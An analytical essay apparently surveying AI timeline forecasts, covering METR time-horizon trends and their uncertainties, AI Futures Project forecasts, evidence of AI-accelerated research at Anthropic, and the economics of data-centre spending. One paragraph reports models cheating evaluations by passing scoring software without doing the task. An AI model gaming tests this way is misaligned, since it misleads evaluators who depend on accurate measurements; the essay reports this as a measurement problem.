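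A related trend has also run ahead of its forecast. *Think Fast* measured horizons for models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, although this estimate is also rough because Astra solved so many of the tasks.

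### Three doubling times from overlapping data

METR's January release supports three different doubling times, depending on where the line starts:

- **From 2019:** 196 days, or between six and seven months.
- **From 2023:** 131 days, or a little over four months.
- **From 2024:** 89 days, or just under three months.

The horizon grows 3.6x a year at the slowest of these rates and 17x at the fastest. The shorter doubling times suggest progress sped up, but they also rest on fewer models, and part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. With METR's old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

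The choice matters a lot when a forecaster extends the trend line. A working month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, and a working year of 2,000 hours is seven.

| Doubling time | Years to month-long tasks | Years to year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 4.1 |

Counting from spring 2026, a model would complete half of year-long tasks by about the end of 2027, the summer of 2028 or the spring of 2030, depending on the row of the table. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that models would reach month-long tasks in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Even the slowest row now gives 2028 for those tasks, because the starting horizon is much longer.

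Errors in the starting point have a smaller effect. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was eight hours, every date moves later by one doubling, or three to seven months. A forecaster who wants 80% reliability, and assumes that the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, would add another six to 18 months.

Nobody knows which doubling time will last. *METR Time Horizons* calculates recent growth at about 10x a year but forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Kwa and colleagues also thought that slower growth in compute could slow the trend, while automated AI research could speed it up.

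### How reliable the longest readings are

Most of the information about the best models comes from the longest tasks, and METR has few of them, none longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, it has timed people on only five and estimated the length of the rest. If those estimates are consistently too high, METR has overstated the newest models' horizons, and part of the recent acceleration is an error.

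In March, METR (2026) examined how much its results depend on the method of analysis. It had just found a mistake in its software that penalised steep curves and so made all the fitted curves too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so its 50% point lies near the edge of the data. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the estimated horizon.

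In another test, METR counted Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. This lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole original curve, which lengthened the horizon. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

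The seven-hour figure for Opus 4.6 depends on even fewer tasks. Nearly all of the difference from 12 hours comes from five public machine-learning problems where the model did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar problems elsewhere. METR therefore suspects that the gap simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

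Human completion times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose length was overestimated. Correcting for this might shorten the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

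Cheating has become another source of uncertainty. Models sometimes pass the scoring software without doing the task, so METR's reviewers search the attempts for cheating and correct the scores. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, the horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. The highest value is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings, or over two and a half years of progress on the seven-month trend.

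Outside critics have focused on the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original data included only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 stood. Because METR publishes each task's topic, a company could improve its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better.

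METR's researchers accept much of this. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said that good tasks are expensive, so the team made about as few as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) adds that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, since the same tasks affect all the models. METR also advises against treating a 10% or 20% lead as meaningful.

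The small sample weakens claims about the last few months more than claims about the overall trend. The time horizon has grown more than 20,000-fold since GPT-2, so a factor-of-two error at either end barely changes the slope of the trend. But a forecaster who wants to know whether progress sped up in 2026 has to rely on METR's weakest measurements.

### What the tasks leave out

A model can have a long horizon in software and a very short one elsewhere. METR found roughly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The January note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Trends in other fields also look exponential, but forecasting the automation of most work requires knowing how far behind the slowest important field is.

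METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with complete instructions, an automatic test of success and no need to work with other people. Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. Messiness may therefore delay when models gain a given ability without slowing the trend, but none of the tasks is as messy as an ordinary job.

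Familiarity with a project also affects how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming work to contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI models' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. At those ratios, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to about one to three hours of work by someone who knows the project.

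Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI forecasts, has objected to the 50% success threshold. A worker who fails half the time is of little use when mistakes are costly or hard to spot. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a first estimate that the model could complete tasks lasting four hours 49 minutes with 50% success, but only 27-minute tasks with 80% success, about the same as older models.

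METR replies that the 80% horizon has doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon, every 204 days in the 2025 paper, so requiring a higher success rate makes the forecast date later but doesn't change the growth rate. This is only partly convincing, because METR fits both horizons with one two-parameter curve, so they aren't separate measurements. Better results on very long tasks can even lower the 80% figure. Some work also needs success rates of 98% or more. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, which is more than its whole suite contains. Nobody has yet measured whether horizons at such high success rates grow equally fast.

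### How the AI Futures Project gets a date

An extrapolated horizon is still not a forecast of AGI, because someone has to decide how long a horizon is enough. The AI Futures Project does this for its software-engineering milestone, the Automated Coder. The project's model works in three steps:

1. Choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
2. Use the past relationship between horizons and effective compute to estimate how much effective compute that horizon requires.
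3. Project the growth of effective compute, including any increase that comes from AI speeding up AI research.

Small assumptions have the largest effect in the second step. A system that could do everything people can do could complete tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. For AI to reach that point, the doublings must eventually come faster and faster. The model's "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. According to METR's January note, varying this parameter alone across plausible values moves the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

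A simplified version in calendar time shows why. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take 4 × (1 − r^n) ÷ (1 − r) months, or 4n months if r is 1.

| Each doubling takes | Work year (7 doublings from 16 hours) | 131 work years (14 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 21 months | 31 months |
| The same time | 28 months | 56 months |
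| 10% more time than the last | 38 months | 112 months |

In the top row, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The top and bottom rows differ by 17 months for year-long tasks and by nearly seven years for the much more demanding target. There is not enough data yet to determine r. Kwa and colleagues found that a steady exponential fitted the measurements up to March 2025 much better than a curve that accelerates towards infinity, but a value of r slightly below 1 would have been hard to detect over so few doublings.

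By mid-2026 the project was also using coding uplift and company revenue as evidence. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's or programmer's output. It is a more direct input to the third step of the model than a benchmark score, because it describes how much AI speeds up the work of building better AI. But it is hard to measure. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His estimate assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

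METR has also tried comparing the cost of AI agents with the cost of people doing the same work, which it calls an "expenditure horizon". The Decoder notes that this measures what AI can do alone and provides very little information about uplift, which researchers would have to measure by comparing the same people working with and without AI.

An advantage of revenue as a signal is that it reflects real work customers pay for, much of it outside METR's suite. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in the first part of 2026. But growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which had been growing about 10x a year, became a larger share of the total. Such a shift can raise the combined growth rate even if no single company's growth rate rises.

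### From AI 2027 to later dates and back

The AI Futures Project became widely known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems learn to write code autonomously in 2027, take over AI research and reach superintelligence later that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the project and led the work. By the time the scenario came out, he thought events would probably move more slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives his median forecast as 2028 and compares the scenario to an "80th percentile" fast case.

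| Published | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 |
| December 2025 | The project's model: Automated Coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | The project's model: superintelligence | July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median: Automated Coder | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| November 2026 | Eli Lifland's median: superhuman AI researcher | 2027, previously about 2030 |

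The December 2025 values come from *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese trade-press article by 一色. It attributes the later dates to a new model that accounts for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. Newspapers reported a delay of about three years, which overstates how far the forecasters had moved because it compares a fast scenario with a central estimate. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo's estimate of "around 2030", two years later than his median in April.

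Three months later he had moved most of the way back. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and ranked first in a RAND forecasting programme, moved his own median earlier by a similar amount. A mid-year update made the dates only slightly earlier.

The project also graded *AI 2027* against events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario expected after two years would take about three. The project later put the figure at 70% to 90%. But the measures behind the average differed widely. As Second Thoughts points out, the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level. Uplift was the most important prediction because the story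 of *AI 2027* depends on AI accelerating its own development. According to a reply on Second Thoughts, apparently from one of the scenario's authors, company revenue has since overtaken the forecast, having been at 80% of it when the project did its grading.

### The dispute over acceleration

In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that published measures of AI progress still showed no sign of an intelligence explosion. Two months later METR reported evidence of acceleration from inside Anthropic. METR's researchers had worked there from 12 August to 29 October with access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR measured this with Anthropic's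 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does not directly measure time horizons.

METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace has doubled, AI use alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. Anthropic's staff had estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Staff gave them quickly in informal polls, and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

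Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out serious limits of the report. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look better by comparison. METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing the causes could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the cuts make the report harder to check.

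Naam's argument and METR's result can both be right about the data they use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress, but that adding the internal models makes this reading untenable. Outsiders can test this once Anthropic releases those models or their successors. Until then, the case for acceleration depends on trusting METR's judgement about evidence that few others have seen.

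The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply in its "Q3.5" update of November 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The team calls METR's report the largest single influence on the change and calculates that, if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of its forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher, able to take over AI research, in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

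Kokotajlo had given acceleration on this scale only about a 4% chance. One surprise of that size may be bad luck, or his earlier distribution may have been too narrow. Mowshowitz thinks others are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says much of the evidence had been available for months to anyone who took the companies' statements seriously. Lifland moved his median by about three years after a report whose central estimate could be anywhere from a modest speed-up to a tripling. If later data favour the lower end, his new date could move almost as far again.

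## Spending on AI data centres as a forecast

Outsiders can see how much companies are spending on the computers that run AI models, though they can't inspect unreleased models such as those behind METR's report on Anthropic. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company puts into long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. A data centre takes a year or two to build and several more to earn back its cost, so a company that orders one is forecasting demand for AI and loses money if the forecast is too high. Sarma and colleagues call capital investment "informed bets by actors with skin in the game" and count it among the inputs that have predictive value.

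Spending on AI data centres is a bet on revenue over the next several years. It is reasonable to take a bet of this size seriously, because investors lose money if they are wrong, while survey respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. To learn anything from it about AGI, we have to work out how much revenue would justify the spending and whether anything short of AGI could generate that much.

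### Plans for 2026 and 2027

Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. Their plans for 2026 totalled about $725 billion after first-quarter results. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720 billion to $740 billion after the October results.

| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October | Spent July to September |
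|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |

The third-quarter total of $210 billion was 84% higher than a year earlier. Analysts had expected Microsoft to spend $50.7 billion in the quarter, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Unlike the other companies, Microsoft did not raise its spending plan for the year. Fitzgerald writes that it cut the plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, but The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports unchanged guidance. If Fitzgerald is right, the cut reflects a supply problem rather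 than weaker confidence in AI.

None of the four has given a figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), from the Italian outlet LaC News24, reports that Bank of America's estimate for the big cloud companies goes up to $1.163 trillion, about $163 billion more than their own cash flow would cover.

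A company's capex also excludes the computing capacity it rents. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's capex in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, while its bill for compute and infrastructure was nearly $9 billion. Anthropic rents most of its computers, so their purchase appears in the accounts of Amazon, Google and others. By the end of September, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases over the coming years, nearly all for compute.

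### What the spending has to earn

A standard loan formula gives the yearly earnings needed to recover an investment K over n years with a return of r:

yearly earnings = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

If companies write off $725 billion over five years and want a 10% return, they must earn about $191 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. If those costs take an assumed 40% of revenue, customers must pay about $319 billion a year.

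The yearly requirement depends heavily on the write-off period. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The rest went on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. If that split applies to the whole $725 billion and the buildings last 20 years, the yearly requirement falls to $138 billion. But if the servers are worthless after three years, it rises to $219 billion.

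AI sales are still well below $319 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was another $17 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue for that quarter at $10 billion. At that pace, the two companies together would bring in about $108 billion a year. Their figures aren't quite comparable, though. According to the Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

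The data centres' owners also earn money from AI through their cloud businesses. Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon Web Services had combined revenue of $110 billion in the third quarter. Based on their growth rates, that was an increase of about $39 billion on a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate. On the same assumptions as before, the $410 billion spent in 2025 requires about $180 billion of revenue a year. Cloud growth alone therefore comes close to covering the 2025 spending, although some of that growth is unrelated to AI. We can't add this revenue to the AI companies' sales, because Anthropic passes much of what its customers pay on to Amazon and Google as rent.

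American employers pay roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries. The $191 billion is about 1.5% of that, and $319 billion is about 2.5%. AI could earn this much by replacing a small share of workers, or by making many workers slightly more productive and charging their employers for it. Even the higher figure is slightly less than Google's advertising revenue, which is about $328 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. So the 2026 spending makes sense if AI becomes another very large software business.

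The spending also makes sense as a bet on AGI, even if AGI is unlikely. Suppose AGI would earn its owners $1.3 trillion a year, a tenth of American wages, and anything less would earn nothing. A 15% chance of AGI would then have an expected value of $195 billion a year, about the same as a software business guaranteed to earn the required $191 billion. An outsider who sees only the spending cannot tell whether the buyer is betting on AGI or on ordinary software revenue.

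More years of growth in spending would narrow the possibilities. If the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, their purchases from 2025 to 2027 must together earn about $563 billion a year, and customers would have to pay about $940 billion a year. That is nearly nine times the current sales of OpenAI and Anthropic and more than twice the revenue of the three cloud businesses, but only about 7% of American wages, and many of the customers are in other countries. Amazon's management has already described a future on this scale without AGI, telling investors that its cloud business could have a trillion dollars of revenue in five to ten years.

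### Spending more than belief justifies

Alphabet has reason to buy chips even if its managers expect little from AGI. People increasingly read AI summaries instead of clicking on links, and growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). By the five-year calculation, Alphabet needs to earn about $53 billion a year on its $200 billion of capex. Protecting a sixth of its advertising revenue would cover that, before running costs. Its rivals have the same incentive, so they can all spend more than they would if they could agree to stop. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) says investors worry both that companies are overspending and that companies that spend too little will fall behind.

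Until recently, these companies also had more cash than they could readily invest. A firm that would otherwise buy back its own shares can afford a speculative data centre, particularly when regulators would probably block a large acquisition. This explanation is weaker now that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capex, has fallen to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The companies now have to persuade lenders and shareholders to pay for part of the expansion, which makes the spending a somewhat better sign of confidence. But a bank that lends to Alphabet relies mostly on its advertising income, and can expect to be repaid whether or not the AI investment succeeds.

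Finally, suppliers sometimes finance their customers. When a chipmaker buys shares in an AI company, the company can use the money to rent more chips. The chipmaker's belief in AI then counts twice, once as its own investment and again as its customer's demand.

Statements to investors give another clue to what the spending is for. Fitzgerald counted how often executives mentioned superintelligence on earnings calls and found no mentions on Amazon's or Google's third-quarter calls.

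### Spending less than belief justifies

A company can also be confident that AGI is near and still buy far less compute than AGI would seem to require. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Amodei had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't then buying every chip it could.

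Amodei answered that a company has to reserve data centres a year or two before it uses them. Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion in annualised revenue, which had been growing tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so Anthropic could have ordered $1 trillion a year of compute. But revenue would reach only $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year, or $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late. Amodei said that after such an order even $800 billion in revenue would mean bankruptcy, because nothing could cover the difference.

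He was also less sure about revenue than about the technology. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might take one or two years to follow the arrival of the "geniuses", and five at the very most. Drugs still have to go through trials, for example, and companies need time to change how they work. Anthropic therefore bought enough computing capacity to benefit from strong growth, but not enough to serve a full tenfold increase.

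Patel objected that a company with real geniuses in its data centre would not have to wait for customers, because it could start its own businesses or put the geniuses to work on better AI. Amodei replied that research compute has diminishing returns, so $1 trillion a year might buy little more progress than $300 billion, and that the world couldn't produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027 anyway. Patel also said that Anthropic's purchases were consistent with expecting trillions in revenue to be ten years away. Amodei rejected that view and said he found it hard to imagine that the industry would not reach trillions in revenue before 2030.

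Patel's point still matters for inferring timelines from capex. If caution about revenue leads someone who expects short timelines to spend the same amount as someone with more moderate expectations, the amount spent doesn't show which of them expects short timelines.

Anthropic's later results show how quickly this risk can appear. Its revenue grew 144% in the second quarter but 47% in the third. The third-quarter rate compounds to about 4.7x a year, slightly below the fivefold growth in Amodei's example. Anthropic withstood the slowdown easily because it had not bought compute on the assumption of tenfold growth. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within 12 months, about the same as its annualised third-quarter revenue, and that it had $131.8 billion in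 cash and short-term investments.

The later payments are riskier. Tully examined seven compute contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of them by value. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the company's customers can leave at any time. If the data centre boom came two years early, Alphabet could absorb it at some cost to its shareholders, but a company whose only business is AI might fail before its forecast proved correct.

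### Debt, circular deals and idle chips

Borrowing has grown quickly. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Business Standard reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. Alphabet also had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, which makes much of its future spending difficult to reverse.

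OpenAI depends more on new funding than the large technology companies do. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Reports of its third-quarter operating loss range from $10.9 billion to $13.5 billion. The higher figure is from the Financial Times, as cited in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. But its annualised revenue didn't grow between the end of September and the end of November, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

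Anthropic is the clearest example of circular financing. When it sold shares to the public in November, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC privately bought another $26 billion of shares. Most of these companies supply Anthropic's chips or cloud services, directly or through others. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) lists Anthropic's spending commitments as $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's, $31 billion for Microsoft's and more than $160 billion for Google chips through Broadcom. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) describes possible further financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

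The $26 billion would cover 37% of what Anthropic owes over the next 12 months, but only 3% of its total commitments. If suppliers provided all the possible financing, they would cover about 12% of the total. Customers or other investors must pay the rest, so circular deals can speed up the first few years of construction but cannot sustain construction after that. Anthropic has needed little of its investors' money so far. Its operations produced $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. In the second quarter it earned about $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. But The Tech Portal reports an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

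Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. If 65% of $725 billion goes on servers and networking equipment, a six-year life gives a charge of about $79 billion a year, and a three-year life gives $157 billion. Critics suspect companies choose long lives to make their profits look better. A chip can keep earning money after a faster one comes out, as long as customers have work that doesn't need the newest hardware. But its rent will fall, so a buyer who expected six years of high rent will start earning less than planned well before the chip stops working.

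The best evidence on this would be data on how heavily chips are used and what they rent for, but companies publish little of it, and reports conflict. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) appeared alongside a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Google reports more demand for its data centres than it can meet, and Anthropic complains that its cloud partners won't provide all the capacity it needs. There may be a surplus of some hardware and a shortage of the large, modern clusters that leading AI companies want. Falling rents would be bad for the owners but make AI cheaper to train and use.

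### Railways and optical fibre

Two earlier booms suggest that spending on AI data centres could be a bubble even if AGI is no further away than the companies think. Many critics call the spending a bubble and conclude that AGI must be further away.

In Britain in the 1840s, investors bought shares in railways that often existed only as plans. Parliament approved some 9,500 miles of new line in 1846 alone, several times the length of the existing network. Railway construction peaked in 1847 at about 7% of national income. The four technology companies' 2026 capex equals a little over 2% of America's national income. Railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built about a third of the approved lines. But the network grew from about 2,000 miles to 6,000 between 1843 and 1850, and passenger numbers more than doubled.

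The telecoms boom ended in a similar way. American companies invested more than $500 billion between 1996 and 2001, much of it borrowed, and laid far more optical fibre than anyone could use. They relied on a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the claimed rate but only eightfold at the actual one. Telecoms shares lost about $2 trillion in value, Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt, and by common estimates less than 5% of the fibre was in use after the crash. Equipment makers such as Lucent also lost money, because they had lent customers billions to buy their products. Meanwhile, the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half in 2000 to two-thirds in 2005, helped by cheap capacity that bankrupt companies had left behind.

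In both booms, investors were right that the technology would spread and wrong about how soon it would pay them. This is the mistake Amodei worries about. The precedents are weaker evidence about the future of AI research, though. Railways and fibre only had to carry more traffic using technology that already worked, whereas AGI requires abilities that no system yet has, and we can't infer from the success of railways whether more compute will produce them.

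AI hardware also wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than fibre. A chip that sits idle in 2027 will be worth little by 2032, whereas fibre that nobody used in 2002 was still valuable in 2010. The buildings and power connections would last, but they are a minority of the cost. A crash in AI would therefore leave less behind for the next wave of companies.

### What a crash would mean for timelines

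A crash would mean that revenue had fallen short of what investors expected, or that they had become less willing to wait for it. That would be some evidence, though not strong evidence, for longer timelines, since disappointing AI is one reason for disappointing revenue. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, and thinks a crash before then is 40% likely if AGI is coming by that date and 60% likely if it isn't. After a crash, that person should lower their estimate for AGI by 2035 from 50% to 40%. Higher interest rates or a war over Taiwan could also cause a crash, which would then be even weaker evidence about the technology.

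The larger effect would be on the pace of progress itself, in roughly this order:

1. Investors stop buying AI companies' shares and bonds, or demand much better terms.
2. Companies that have signed fixed contracts save money elsewhere. They keep serving paying customers and cut the compute they use for research.
3. Cloud companies cancel or postpone orders, and chipmakers put off building new factories.
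4. One to three years later, less new compute becomes available than developers had planned for. Algorithmic progress may slow as well, because researchers have less compute for experiments.

Anthropic acknowledges the danger in the second step in its prospectus. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warns that customers pay by usage while many infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default.

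The delay to AGI would depend on how much compute AGI needs. In the earlier worked example, slower compute growth caused a delay more than twice as long for the high compute requirement as for the low one. A crash might slow progress less than that example suggests, because companies would probably finish nearly complete data centres and a well-funded developer could buy a bankrupt rival's capacity cheaply. With the money from its share sale, Anthropic can cover more than three years of payments at the rate due over the next 12 months, though its bills will rise.

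### Whose forecast the spending reflects

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders publish some of the earliest dates for AGI, are also among the largest buyers of compute. If the same executives decide both the dates and the purchases, the purchases mainly show that those executives believe their forecasts. This answers the suspicion that the forecasts are only marketing, but it isn't independent evidence that they are accurate.

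Google, Amazon and Microsoft hardly mention AGI, but they build data centres partly because Anthropic has promised their cloud businesses $252 billion. Their capex therefore partly reflects Anthropic's forecast of its own growth, even though it looks like the separate judgement of three cautious companies. Predicting that AGI will arrive soon also helps an AI company raise money, which pays for data centres that other forecasters then cite as a reason to expect AGI soon. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Capex cannot meet that standard, because those organisations are the ones buying AI infrastructure.

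Some of the spending depends on rapid progress in AI. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic's commitments are therefore more closely tied to AGI than Amazon's, which can pay off if customers move more of their ordinary computing to the cloud.

### Compute in three years and AGI

Capital expenditure is a good leading indicator of compute because the companies sign contracts and begin construction long before the chips start running, and their spending plans have been fairly accurate. In January the four companies expected to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and the midpoint of their October forecasts was about 14% higher. An error of that size is small given that training compute grows several-fold each year.

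Converting spending to compute also gives sensible results. Capex is rising by about 78% in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. Together these figures imply that the companies are buying about 2.7 times as much computing power as in 2025, close to the 2.5x annual growth that Epoch measures in AI chip sales. If capex reaches $1 trillion to $1.16 trillion in 2027, the same calculation gives growth of 2.0x to 2.4x. Total compute would then keep growing quickly through 2028, but a little more slowly than now. A shortage of memory or electricity could still reduce the compute each dollar buys.

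Capex is much weaker evidence about AGI. Companies could be spending at the current level because they expect a large software business, want to protect existing profits, or see a modest chance of something far bigger. The spending is evidence against the claims that AI will soon run out of money and that company leaders don't believe their own predictions.

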